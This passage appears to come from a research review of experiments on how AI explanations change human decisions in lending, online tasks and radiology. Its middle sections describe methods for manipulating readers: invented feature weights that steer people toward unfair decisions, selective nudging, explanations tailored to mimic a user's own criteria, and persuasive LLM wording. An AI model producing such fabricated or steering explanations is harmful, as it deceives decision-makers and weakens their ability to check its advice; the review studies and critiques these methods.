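Explanation A has far more influence than explanation B. It adds 11 switches to the 14 that the recommendation produced alone, but 6 of the 11 are mistakes, so she makes one fewer correct decision than with the recommendation alone. Explanation B adds only one switch overall, but it leads to three more correct decisions because it produces two more good switches and prevents one bad one. A lender that judged explanations by the switch rate would pick A and might conclude that B had no effect.

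The ranking also depends on how much harm mistakes do. If a bad switch does $k$ times as much harm as a good switch does good, explanation A has a net benefit of $15 - 10k$ and explanation B has a net benefit of $12 - 3k$. A ranks higher only when $k$ is below 3/7.

RAIR and RSR leave out the 70 files on which the officer and the AI agreed at the start, including any that both got wrong. They can therefore miss cases where an explanation leads her to drop a doubt she should have kept. Raees and Papangelis describe an older measure of over-reliance, which counts every wrong final decision that matches a wrong recommendation. That measure includes the shared mistakes, so it can attribute errors to the AI that the officer would have made without it.

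Spillner and colleagues' experiment shows how an explanation can change people's minds without helping them judge when to change them. Their 283 online participants, 108 of whom were students, predicted whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out. None reported a job that would make them an expert at this. The AI was right in 11 of 15 cases. When it disagreed with participants, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, slightly below the 73% they would have got by following every recommendation.

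Some participants saw no explanation, while others saw the factors behind the recommendation, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text. The researchers estimate that text multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 compared with no explanation. They report this as people being 6.5 times as likely to switch, but in their statistical model the probability of switching rose from about 36% to about 79%, a little more than double. The odds ratio is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2 to 22.

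That estimate applies to participants without prior experience of AI. With text explanations, they switched in 76.7% of cases when the AI was right and almost as often, in 73.3%, when it was wrong. Experienced participants did better, switching in 51.1% of cases when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong. These subgroup figures are exploratory. The text and bar-chart groups also took part in a second round with a different AI model, so the model may account for some of the difference between them and the group without explanations.

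Participants may not have read much of what persuaded them. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer in one explanation, and 87% of those who saw the explanation didn't comply. They may have read this one less closely than others, because the case was easy and the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. People generally spent about half as long on the AI's output when it agreed with them. But across all cases, they still spent under five seconds on it 44.8% of the time. When someone switches answers, something on the screen changed their mind, but it could have been the AI's reasons or just the fact that it gave some.

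Researchers can also split adherence by whether the AI was right, which doesn't require a first decision. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* with 240 online participants in Germany and Austria who had experience buying or assessing used cars, excluding professional dealers and appraisers. Participants judged whether 16 cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The researchers selected the cars so that the AI was right on 75% of them.

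Written explanations raised adherence from 69.9% to 74.6% when the AI was right, and from 60.0% to 62.3% when it was wrong. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, which was statistically significant in the planned one-sided test. But the change in adherence did not differ reliably between right and wrong recommendations, so the experiment provides no evidence that explanations helped people tell them apart. The experiment may have missed a modest improvement, since each person saw only four wrong recommendations.

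When an AI is more accurate than the people using it, their accuracy can rise without their judgment improving. Participants without explanations were right about 62% of the time, so almost anything that made them follow a 75%-accurate AI more often would have raised their accuracy. Mishra and colleagues call the accuracy of the final decision "appropriate reliance", so it is easy to mistake this kind of gain for a better ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

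Another display in the same experiment, a clearer example of the danger, showed some participants separate AI verdicts based on the car's photographs and on its specifications, as well as the overall recommendation. This raised adherence from 69.8% to 74.7% when the AI was right and from 58.1% to 64.2% when it was wrong. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, those changes add about 2 points of accuracy, too little for the experiment to distinguish from chance. If the AI were right less than about 55% of the time and people followed it at the same rates, the display would make them less accurate.

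The extra adherence appeared only when the two verdicts agreed. The researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right, but participants still treated it as confirmation. When the verdicts agreed, participants overrode 25.0% of wrong recommendations, down from 37.5%.

### The best achievable score

An explanation that adds 3 points of accuracy could be a success or a disappointment, depending on how much improvement was possible. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use decision theory to measure the possible improvement. They describe a decision with four main parts: an unknown state of the world, a signal that carries information about it, the actions available, and a utility for each combination of action and state.

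For a loan officer, the state is whether the applicant will repay. The signal is the file, along with the AI's recommendation and any explanation, and the actions are to approve or deny. Suppose the lender earns \$1,000 on a loan that is repaid, loses \$2,000 on a default, and earns nothing when it denies a loan. If 25% of applicants would default, approving everyone without reading the files would earn an average of \$250 per application.

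Now suppose that the files divide applicants into a strong group, with 70% of them and a 10% default rate, and a weak group, with the other 30% and a 60% default rate. Approving a strong applicant earns \$700 on average, and approving a weak one loses \$800. A perfect reader would approve only the strong group and earn \$490 per application. The general formula for this best achievable score is

$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s)\mid V=v\big]\Big]$$

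where $V$ is the information available and $v$ is what it shows in a particular case. The action is $a$, the state is $s$ and the utility is $u(a,s)$. The inner expectation is the average payoff of an action given that information. The reader takes the best action, and the outer expectation averages the result over all cases.

Guo and colleagues then prove that the best achievable score is the same with and without the explanation, assuming that the reader sees everything the model saw. The system computes the explanation from the file and the recommendation, so a perfect reader who has both learns nothing new from it. Under that assumption, an explanation can help only because people overlook facts or weigh them badly. The assumption may not hold at the Chinese lender whose model uses over 20,000 variables, so an explanation there could tell an officer something she didn't know.

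The researchers define three values. The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain from the information in the file, here \$490 minus \$250, or \$240. The human-complementary value is the part of the best achievable score that people's own decisions don't already capture. If officers who see the recommendation alone approve 90% of strong applicants and 50% of weak ones, they earn \$321, which leaves a possible improvement of \$169. The behavioural value is what the explanation adds in practice. If it leads officers to approve only 30% of weak applicants and changes nothing else, they earn \$369, a gain of \$48 per application, or 28% of the possible improvement.

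An officer may also have information that isn't in the file, such as what an applicant told her in an interview. The maximum is then no longer \$490. Guo and colleagues suggest testing for such information by checking whether someone who knew both her decisions and the model's data could score higher than someone who knew only the data.

They applied the framework to two earlier experiments with members of the public. In the first, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the possible gain. Highlighting the words that influenced the model's prediction raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, showing similar reviews raised it by 8, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. The confidence intervals overlap, so something other than the information in the highlights, such as more careful reading,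 may account for much of the benefit.

In the second experiment, participants judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. The effects of the explanations ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. Guo and colleagues found that most of these explanations contained almost nothing useful that people's own judgments had missed. A pilot without explanations would have shown this before the full experiment. A lender could likewise find out which files its officers get wrong, then check whether an explanation contains anything that would help with those.

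### What participants need to know

Calculating a best achievable score also requires a well-defined best decision. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call participants' decisions flawed only if the experiment gave participants enough information to identify the best decision. Participants need to know the possible outcomes, the available actions and how the researchers will score their decisions. They also need some idea of how the information on the screen relates to the outcome, for example from practice cases with known results.

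Hullman and colleagues examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of the 39 that drew conclusions about shortcomings in people's decisions, only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

Suppose an applicant has a 40% chance of default. With the payoffs above, approving the loan loses \$200 on average, so a participant who knows the payoffs should deny it. A participant who hasn't been told the payoffs might assume that a default costs only as much as a repaid loan earns, which would make approval the better choice. The two participants are solving different problems, so we can't judge who reasons better by comparing their decisions.

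Scoring decisions by their outcomes can also count good decisions as mistakes. This applicant has a 60% chance of repaying, so a study that used this method would usually count the denial as a mistake, even though it was the right decision given what anyone could have known. RAIR, RSR and measures of over-reliance have the same problem when researchers define "right" by the outcome. An officer who follows a sensible recommendation that turns out badly then looks over-reliant.

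This argument limits what a study can conclude about errors, but a study can still show influence. If researchers randomly assign explanations and the groups decide differently, the explanations changed decisions, however vague the task was. Studies of professionals avoid some of this vagueness. Loan officers, for example, know roughly what a default costs and how often borrowers default. But what they know from work can mislead them in an experiment, because researchers often include extra wrong recommendations to have enough to analyse. Lai and colleagues, for instance, made the AI wrong on half of the film reviews. An officer who trusts a system because it is usually right at work would look careless in such a test unless someone had told her that its error rate had changed.

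## Do tuned or persuasive explanations change decisions, and for the better?

The most direct test would randomly assign some professionals to see explanations from a system tuned on expert preferences, and others to see an untuned system's explanations or only the recommendation, then compare their decisions. As of October 2026, no published randomised study appears to have done this. Nobody therefore knows how much tuning an explainer on underwriters' preferences changes loan officers' decisions, or whether it improves them.

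One study of professionals compared tuned explanations with untuned ones and another measured decisions, but neither did both. The mortgage professionals who judged LEXMA made the comparison but no lending decisions. The hospital staff studied by Rollwagen and colleagues decided whether to accept changes to a shift plan. Experts had helped to design the prototype they used, which is another way of building professionals' preferences into a system. Its explanations barely changed how many recommendations the staff accepted. Staff who thought the system explained itself well also trusted it more (correlation 0.71). But those who were more confident in their own decisions tended to accept fewer recommendations, and the explanations didn't reliably change that tendency.

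Other experiments did compare the decisions of people who saw tuned, personalised or deliberately persuasive explanations. All took place online, and none tested professionals on their own work.

### Rewarding the right decision

Shu and colleagues came closest to testing preference tuning against an alternative. In their experiment, 693 unpaid visitors to a public research website made 7,455 judgements about whether social media posts were written by AI. They saw lists of features to look for, but no verdicts on the posts. Four versions of the same base model, Alibaba's Qwen3.6, wrote the lists, each version trained in a different way.

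One version, the preference-tuned explainer, learned from an LLM judge's choices between pairs of lists. The judge used criteria such as clarity, relevance and usefulness for the task, and was not given the post's true author.

Another version was trained to answer correctly itself. It wrote a list and then a verdict, and the reward was +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. LEXMA's first reinforcement-learning stage used nearly the same reward.

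The version that the researchers were proposing learned from human decisions. Over four months, 2,452 visitors to the website made 21,263 judgements about other posts, with lists written by three commercial models. The researchers used these judgements to train a simulator, a set of five small neural networks that predicts how readers of a given post and list will answer. They then rewarded the explainer with

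$$r(x,e,y) = \max\{1 + \ln q(x,e,y),\ -5\}$$

Here $x$ is the post, $e$ is the list, $y$ is the post's true origin, and $q$ is the simulator's estimate of the chance that a reader answers correctly. If half of readers would be right, the reward is 1 + ln 0.5, or about 0.31. It is 0.89 if nine in ten would be right, and −1.30 if only one in ten would be. The logarithm therefore gives an especially low reward to lists that mislead most readers. Training also subtracts small penalties for long lists and for drifting from the original model.

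A preference reward doesn't depend on the correct answer $y$, so a list that points readers to the wrong answer can still get the highest reward if the judge likes it. The decision reward depends only on whether the predicted reader gets the post right.

The fourth version used the decision reward too, but an LLM posing as a participant supplied the 21,263 training judgements.

The table gives the accuracy of the people who read each version's lists, adjusted for post difficulty and participant ability. About half of the posts were AI-written, so guessing would give roughly 50%.

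| What the explainer learned from | Participants | All posts | Human-written posts | AI-written posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human decisions | 230 | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| Simulated decisions | 136 | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| Its own correct answers | 119 | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| An LLM judge's preferences | 208 | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

People who read the preference-tuned lists answered "human" for 57.6% of the human-written posts and 55.7% of the AI-written ones, so their answers barely depended on who wrote the post. With lists trained on human decisions, those figures were 66.6% and 39.3%. The decision-trained lists outperformed each of the other three versions by much more than chance would explain. The differences among those three are too small to rank them with confidence.

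The third row is relevant to LEXMA. After training, the explainer in that row gave correct verdicts on 85.7% of test posts, yet people who read its reasons did only slightly better than guessing. Cheng and colleagues argue that such a reward selects explanations that lead to correct decisions. In this experiment, that held for the model but hardly at all for its readers.

Simulated participants were a poor substitute for real ones. The LLM used to simulate them was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% for real visitors in the collection phase. It could already spot AI writing, so its judgements gave little information about what people who can't spot it would need to see. A lender that trained on simulated loan officers to save money would run the same risk.

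The winning version may have succeeded because it hinted at an answer, not because it explained more clearly. One AI-written post in the study described its author as "pumped but pretty nervous too" about a new job. A list of features to look for could include neatly balanced emotional contrasts, which suggest a machine, or informal, emotive language, which suggests a person, and both describe that phrase. In the collection phase, readers recognised AI-written posts 65.3% of the time when the list gave features typical of AI and 37.3% of the time when it gave features typical of people. The posts differed as well as the lists, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it looks very much as if the lists swayed readers' answers.

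An explainer can therefore earn the same decision reward in two ways. It can show the reader a telling detail that she would have missed, or it can work out the answer itself and word the list so that she infers it. Shu and colleagues deliberately left out verdicts so that readers would judge the text themselves and keep control of the decision. But a reader who distrusts the system can discount an open recommendation more easily than one she doesn't recognise as a recommendation.

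A group that saw only a verdict, without an explanation, would have helped to tell the two apart, and it might have done better than all four groups. Anyone who always followed the verdicts of the explainer trained on correct answers would have been right about 86% of the time, though people might well not have followed them.

The experiment also lacked a group with untuned lists. The closest comparison is the collection phase, which used commercial models that had not been trained for this task. Readers given lists by GPT-5.4 were 66% accurate on human-written posts and 37% accurate on AI-written ones, while those given lists by Google's Gemini 3.1 were 56% and 47% accurate. Both average about 51%. Changing the model seems to have changed which answer readers favoured, but not how well they told the posts apart. Readers were about as accurate with the preference-tuned lists, which suggests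 that tuning did little to help or harm them, but the two phases used different posts and took place in different months.

The uneven group sizes are a reason for some caution. The researchers attribute them to random assignment, but if every visitor had an equal chance of joining each group, a split as uneven as 230 and 119 would almost never happen. The website may have assigned people in unequal shares, which would be harmless. But if dropout rates differed between groups, the people who stayed might not be comparable. The gap between 63.7% and 51.0% is probably too large for dropout alone to explain.

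The preference-tuned version was trained on an LLM's preferences, so its failure doesn't show that tuning on the choices of underwriters, who know their field, would also fail. Underwriters would also have less room to improve than the visitors, who started near chance. The decision reward would be harder to use in lending because it needs the right answer for every training case. The researchers had those answers because they had produced the AI-written posts themselves, but a lender would not know the right answer for applicants it turned away.

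### Steering towards a chosen decision

A model that predicts how readers will react can be used to design explanations that push them toward any decision, including a wrong one. Li and Yin (2024) had already done this with feature weights, the kind of explanation that SHAP produces, in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*.

The researchers used four tasks: guessing whether someone earns more than \$50,000, predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, judging whether a text is biased, and judging whether a text is toxic. 272 online participants each made 15 decisions, with an AI recommendation and a set of weights shown beside every case. For each task, the researchers then trained a small neural network to predict a person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the weights. These behaviour models predicted 65% to 79% of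 decisions correctly.

The researchers then turned the question round and searched for the weights most likely to produce the decision they wanted:

$$e' = \arg\max_{e}\ P_H(\hat d \mid x, m, e) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i e_i\Big) = \operatorname{sign}(m)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the case, $m$ is the AI's recommendation, coded as +1 or −1, and $\hat d$ is the decision the manipulator wants. $P_H$ is the behaviour model's estimate of the chance that a person will make that decision, and $e_i$ is the weight shown for feature $i$. The condition requires only that the weights add up in favour of the recommendation.

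That condition is the only connection between the explanation and the AI. The search starts from random weights and needs no access to the model that made the recommendation, so the explanation is made up. Suppose an AI recommends denying a loan and a manipulator wants the loan officer to approve it. He can't change the recommendation, but he can show her a few small weights that barely add up to a denial. If he wants her to deny the loan, he can show her one very large weight on whichever fact alarms her most.

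In the first test, the researchers played an adversary who wanted people to decide unfairly. In the income task, the adversary wanted participants to judge that every man earned more than \$50,000 and every woman earned less. In the reoffending task, the adversary wanted them to predict that every Black defendant would reoffend and no white defendant would. Between 65 and 92 online participants per task saw the invented weights, while others saw genuine explanations from SHAP or LIME, another common method for calculating weights. All participants in a task saw the same AI recommendations.

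The invented weights made people's decisions less fair. They significantly widened the gap in false positives between men and women in the income task, and between Black and white defendants in the reoffending task. In the task on biased texts, they widened the gap in false negatives between Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning texts. In the task on toxic texts, the effect fell just short of statistical significance. The effect appeared on only one of the two measures of unfairness in each task, so the adversary had only partial influence over people's decisions.

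Participants rated the invented weights about as useful and transparent as the genuine ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to notice anything wrong, which goes slightly beyond the data because each participant saw only one kind of explanation and nobody asked them to look for fakes. But the ratings do show that a user satisfaction survey would not have alerted a manager to the invented weights.

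The second test used the same method to try to improve decisions. Its target was a statistical combination of the AI's recommendation and people's own independent decisions, which is often more accurate than either. Accuracy was significantly higher than with SHAP and LIME in three of the four tasks. The exception was toxicity, where people were already right more than 80% of the time. The researchers recruited these participants separately, after the first test, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. Neither test had a group that saw only the recommendation, so it is also unclear whether the helpful weights were better than no explanation.

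The helpful weights were as made up as the harmful ones. People decided better because the researchers had chosen better targets. A system that has already computed a better answer could just display it. Shu and colleagues similarly object that this method picks a response for people instead of helping them understand the task. Part of this objection also applies to their own reward, because it credits a correct response however the list produces it.

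A system can steer users without showing false weights, by choosing which explanations to show or emphasise. Fukuchi and Yamada (2024), in *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?*, review their own trials of an approach in which a user model predicts the effect of each choice. The system then guides users towards the AI's suggested decision without forcing it on them. A loan officer might see only accurate reasons and still get a misleading picture because the system left out the ones likely to make her hesitate. *From Text to Trust* (2025) applies a related idea to prose, with an algorithm that selects analyses written by an LLM. It was significantly more likely to select an analysis that supported the AI's recommendation when the recommendation was right. A well-meaning designer would want that result, but the algorithm follows whatever target its designer sets.

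Li and Yin's participants were workers on the platform Prolific, and professionals might be harder to fool. The job-centre counsellors studied by Wan and colleagues reacted strongly when a weight contradicted their beliefs, so they might at least notice an absurd one. But a behaviour model trained on counsellors' own decisions would probably learn to avoid weights that provoke this reaction. It also wouldn't need much data, since Li and Yin's models learned from roughly 600 to 1,200 decisions per task. A lender that logs what its officers see and decide could collect that many in its normal business, so Li and Yin warn that organisations need to protect these records.

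### Matching the reader's own criteria

Most developers have no interest in making anyone decide unfairly, but they may well want explanations that feel natural to the reader, and these can also steer decisions. Preference tuning can make explanations feel more natural in this way when experts favour reasons that match their own.

Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, tested what happens when explanations move in that direction. Their 167 online participants first made a series of decisions without AI, and the researchers estimated from these which criteria each person used. In the main phase, participants made a decision, saw the AI's advice and an explanation, and then decided again. The AI's advice was always genuine. The researchers altered only the explanation, by mixing the AI's criteria with the participant's:

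$$e_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,e_{\text{AI}} + \alpha\,e_{\text{user}}$$

The explanation reflects only the AI's criteria when α is 0 and only the participant's when α is 1. Each participant saw ten cases at each of five α levels, in random order, and didn't know the explanations had been adjusted.

For the loan applicant whose predicted risk of default was 45 points above average, the AI's real weights were +30 for his debts, +20 for his short time in the job and −5 for his savings. Suppose the loan officer's past decisions suggest she would put +40 on the debts, nothing on the job and +5 on the savings. At an α of 0.75, she would see +37.5 for the debts, +5 for the job and +2.5 for the savings. The total is still 45, but the job now appears to add only 5 points when it actually added 20, so she loses the chance to notice that she and the AI disagree about it.

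One of the three tasks, predicting whether someone earned more than \$50,000, had an objectively correct answer. Another, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, represented high-stakes decisions. The third, predicting whether a person would want a second date, was largely a matter of taste.

In the income task, people agreed with the AI significantly more often when α was 0.75 or higher than when they saw the AI's real criteria. In the dating task, an α as low as 0.25 raised agreement. The AI's advice was identical throughout, so participants agreed with it more because its reasoning appeared to match their own.

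This method derives $e_{\text{user}}$ from the reader's habits, so the explanation doesn't depend on whether the AI is right. If a loan officer habitually gives too much weight to debt, an aligned explanation will confirm that habit on the files where it misleads her. Her average accuracy could still rise if the AI is more accurate than she is.

In the reoffending task, trust and satisfaction rose but agreement did not change significantly, whereas Li and Yin found that decisions changed and ratings stayed the same. Ratings are therefore not a reliable sign of whether an explanation influenced decisions. Yang and colleagues still warn that people who trust a system more may come to check it less, but the experiment was too short to test this.

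The reoffending result doesn't establish that agreement would also hold steady when professionals make high-stakes decisions. The participants' answers didn't affect any defendant's freedom. The tasks also differed in more than their stakes, for example in how much people already knew about the subject, and any of these differences could explain the result. A parole officer bears real responsibility, but she also sees many cases in a row, often under time pressure, and an online experiment doesn't show whether the responsibility or the workload and time pressure would matter more.

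The study also found that the more closely explanations matched people's criteria, the less participants differed in how easily the explanations swayed them. This might be the most worrying result for an organisation. A bank with ten loan officers benefits from having a few stubborn ones, because they will question a bad recommendation that the others accept. If personalised explanations persuade the stubborn officers too, the bank loses that check, even if average agreement rises only a little.

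After the main phase, the researchers revealed the adjustment and asked participants what they thought of it. For high-stakes decisions, 71.8% disagreed with adjusting explanations, 95.2% said that disclosure was necessary, and 64.7% said that it should be mandatory. Participants were more accepting of the adjustment when the decision was subjective or had low stakes, but they expected disclosure even for tasks where they found the adjustment acceptable.

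These views come from the people whose decisions were steered. Defendants or loan applicants might object more strongly, since they bear the consequences and never see the explanation. People may also say they want disclosure but make little use of it. The experiment didn't test whether a label such as "adjusted to match your criteria" would have stopped the adjustment from steering decisions.

### Persuasive wording

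An LLM can make an explanation more persuasive if asked, without special training or a model of the reader. Marusich and colleagues showed that explanations from GPT-4o raised reliance without raising accuracy, but they designed their experiment mainly to test whether more persuasive wording has more effect.

The experiment compared four groups of 80 online participants, with half of each group guessing incomes and half guessing whether a pupil would pass a class. One group saw only the AI's prediction, while the other three also saw an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive. The explanations always argued for the model's actual prediction. The prompts for the neutral and mild versions differed only in their last instruction, which in the mild version told the model to use "a persuasive style". Each participant judged 20 cases, rating their confidence in each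 judgment before learning whether it was right.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered three hypotheses. They expected that as explanations became more persuasive, people would become less accurate, follow the AI more often, and be less well calibrated, meaning that their confidence would be less closely linked to how often they were right. They expected neutral explanations not to reduce accuracy.

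Contrary to the hypothesis, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions in either dataset. But with 80 people judging 20 cases each, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of two or three percentage points, which would matter to a lender with thousands of files.

As hypothesized, people followed the AI more often when they had an explanation, but contrary to the hypothesis, the effect didn't grow with the amount of persuasion. Only neutral explanations clearly increased reliance over the prediction alone. The increase from mildly persuasive explanations was borderline, and reliance seemed to drop again with extremely persuasive ones. The researchers found no good evidence that any of the explanations affected calibration.

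Accuracy did not rise with reliance, even though the AI was right about 70% of the time. To find out why, the researchers ran an exploratory analysis that separated correct predictions from incorrect ones. People who saw only the prediction were fairly good at telling the two apart. In the groups with explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and sometimes more. If this result holds up, the explanations made people less discerning, and the harm from following the AI more often when it was wrong roughly cancelled the benefit of following it more often when it was right.

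Two other results are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In the two persuasive conditions, 22.5% and 23.8% of participants were more accurate than the AI, compared with 30.0% and 31.2% in the other two conditions, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants also took much longer to answer after reading the extremely persuasive explanations, perhaps because they were deciding what to make of them.

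The researchers wanted the explanations to differ only in how persuasive they were, but they acknowledge that the extreme ones also contained exaggerated and manipulative language. They point out that exaggeration is a common persuasive technique, so it is difficult to separate from persuasiveness. This makes the drop in reliance hard to interpret. People may resist strong persuasion, or they may only resist text that reads like an advertisement. The experiment provides little evidence about how they would respond to a skilled persuader, who would avoid gushing.

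People who saw explanations also had to wait before deciding, because the text appeared word by word and the answer buttons appeared only when it was complete. Some of the difference in reliance between them and the prediction-only group could come from this wait. The wait doesn't affect comparisons between the three kinds of explanation in the same way, since the explanations were roughly similar in length.

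The neutral explanations influenced people most, and they are the kind a bank would install. It may therefore matter little that a loan officer would probably be quicker than these participants to see through an overblown argument about a mortgage. The participants also learned the right answer after every case, as few professionals do, so they could find out within minutes that the AI was often wrong. A loan officer may wait years to see whether a borrower repays. She would be more vulnerable to bad advice than the participants were, if feedback helped them resist it.

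An explanation's tone can matter even when its content stays the same. In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025) ran three experiments with 845 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in total. An LLM rewrote the same explanations in several tones, such as formal, authoritative and humorous. Participants judged each case without an explanation, then with a neutral one, and finally with one in the tone assigned to their group. A control group saw the neutral tone both times.

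In the first experiment, people rated how much they wanted to see invented films. Tone had no significant overall effect, but its effect varied from person to person. Older participants tended to raise their ratings after reading formal text and lower them after reading romantic text, with correlations of 0.31 and −0.31. In the second experiment, people gave their opinions on controversial topics such as school uniforms, and tone affected their answers regardless of who they were. In the third, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and the effect of tone again depended on the person.

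The film and opinion tasks had no right answers, so their results show that people were influenced, but not whether their decisions got better or worse. Predicting reoffending is the closest task to professional work, but these participants had no training in it. Most professionals also expect a formal tone in work documents, so they may not notice it.

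## What do explanations do to clinicians' decisions?

Most participants in the experiments on tuned and persuasive explanations had no training in the decisions they made. Other researchers have tested explanations on doctors and medical students, but none of those explanations came from a system tuned on doctors' preferences.

An AI can influence doctors without explaining anything. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments in which physicians treated a series of fictitious patients. An AI system had labelled each patient as either highly or barely sensitive to the treatment, when in fact all the patients were equally sensitive. The physicians saw how each patient responded, so they could have discovered the error by comparing results across the two labels, but they struggled to do so. Doctors on a ward would find it harder still, because they see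 fewer similar patients and often don't learn how those patients fared.

The study didn't test explanations, so their effect has to come from experiments that vary what doctors see alongside the recommendation.

### Explanations of chest X-rays

In 2022, 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and 88 in internal or emergency medicine, each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI tool. Three-quarters were residents, qualified doctors still training in a specialty. The tool was right on six of the eight X-rays. Some physicians were randomly assigned to see a box around the region that supposedly led to the tool's diagnosis, and others to see a typical example of the disease it had named.

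When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes gave the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw examples. When the advice was wrong, physicians who saw boxes were correct 23.6% of the time, compared with 26.1% for those who saw examples. The second difference could easily be due to chance, since each physician saw only two wrong recommendations.

Everyone in this experiment saw one of the two explanations, so we can't tell whether either was better than a recommendation alone. There was also no group without AI, so we don't know how many of the mistakes came from following wrong advice and how many the physicians would have made anyway. Some of the X-rays were hard. Even when the tool correctly reported a rib fracture, only 64% of physicians who saw boxes and 46% of those who saw examples gave that diagnosis.

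Much of the boxes' advantage comes from two X-rays, one showing the fracture and the other a hiatus hernia. Without them, the gap when the advice is right shrinks from 7.5 points to 3.7. A box shows a doctor where to look for something small, which a picture of another patient's fracture doesn't do.

Physicians also spent less time on the advice when they saw boxes, about 19 seconds instead of 23, and moved towards it faster whether it was right or wrong. The researchers interpret this as reliance without verification, but boxes might also be quicker to check, at least when the advice is right.

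*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports an experiment in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, using AI either with or without explanations. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to X-rays with and without lesions, averaged 79.1% with unexplained AI and 83.8% with explanations. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.1 to 8.3 points. Both groups detected the same share of the disease, 90.4%, so the improvement must have come from fewer false alarms. The share of healthy X-rays that radiologists correctly cleared rose from about 68% to about 77%, which would spare some patients a needless follow-up scan.

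An AI's explanation can be correct when its advice is wrong, or the reverse. For example, an AI might accurately describe a white patch at the base of a lung but mistake fluid for pneumonia. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) tested such combinations on 85 doctors and medical students, who each read 80 chest X-rays with one of three types of explanation or none. Explanations helped when their quality matched the quality of the advice. Readers performed worse when correct advice came with an explanation containing many errors, and they were more likely to accept wrong advice when the explanation was correct.

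A bad explanation can be useful if it leads a doctor to doubt a bad recommendation. But an accurate description of the X-ray makes the conclusion seem accurate too, even when it is wrong.

Clinicians don't always heed warning signs in an AI's explanations. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias. The drop includes the harm from the biased advice itself, so it doesn't measure the effect of the explanations alone.

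### Which written explanation helped radiologists?

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways an LLM can explain a diagnosis. In the experiment, 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience each diagnosed the same 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz, typing their answers instead of choosing from a list.

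A control group of 24 had no AI. The others saw output from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 from early 2024, in one of three formats:

- **Brief output:** one diagnosis, with little or no explanation.
- **Differential diagnosis:** five possible diagnoses, from most to least likely, with a short justification for each.
- **Chain of thought:** one diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning from the symptoms and images.

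The table shows how often the AI's diagnosis was right, how much each format improved on the control group, and how often radiologists followed right and wrong diagnoses. For the differential diagnosis format, the AI's answer is the diagnosis it ranked first. The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations.

| Format | Radiologists | AI's accuracy | Gain over no AI | Followed when AI right | Followed when AI wrong |
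|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief output | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Differential diagnosis | 30 | 65% | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Chain of thought | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the chain-of-thought gain was clearly larger than chance would explain. Radiologists in the chain-of-thought group also did 7.2 points better than those with the brief output, although the 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2.

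Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought) helps doctors spot the AI's errors. Their data support this when chain of thought is compared with the differential diagnosis, but not when it is compared with the brief output. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with chain of thought and with the brief output. With chain of thought, they followed correct diagnoses more often and were also shown more of them.

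Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations, which is a problem for the comparison. It diagnosed 16 of the 20 cases correctly instead of 15, a difference of 5 percentage points. Better advice could therefore account for a good part of the 7.2-point lead.

The researchers tried to separate the effect of the explanation format from the effect of the AI's correctness in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with chain of thought as with the brief output. When they kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, accuracy was 89.6% with the brief output, 95.8% with the differential diagnosis and 94.0% with chain of thought, and chain of thought had no significant advantage. The second comparison is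 cleaner, but it has fewer cases and leaves out those where the AI's help made the most difference. The chain-of-thought system helped radiologists, but it is uncertain how much of that was due to the explanation.

The differential diagnosis did worst because radiologists often accepted its first choice when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. That can't fully explain the errors, because in three of the seven cases where the first choice was wrong, the right diagnosis was second on the list.

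In this experiment, the AI alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. A doctor who copied the chain-of-thought diagnosis every time would have scored 80%.

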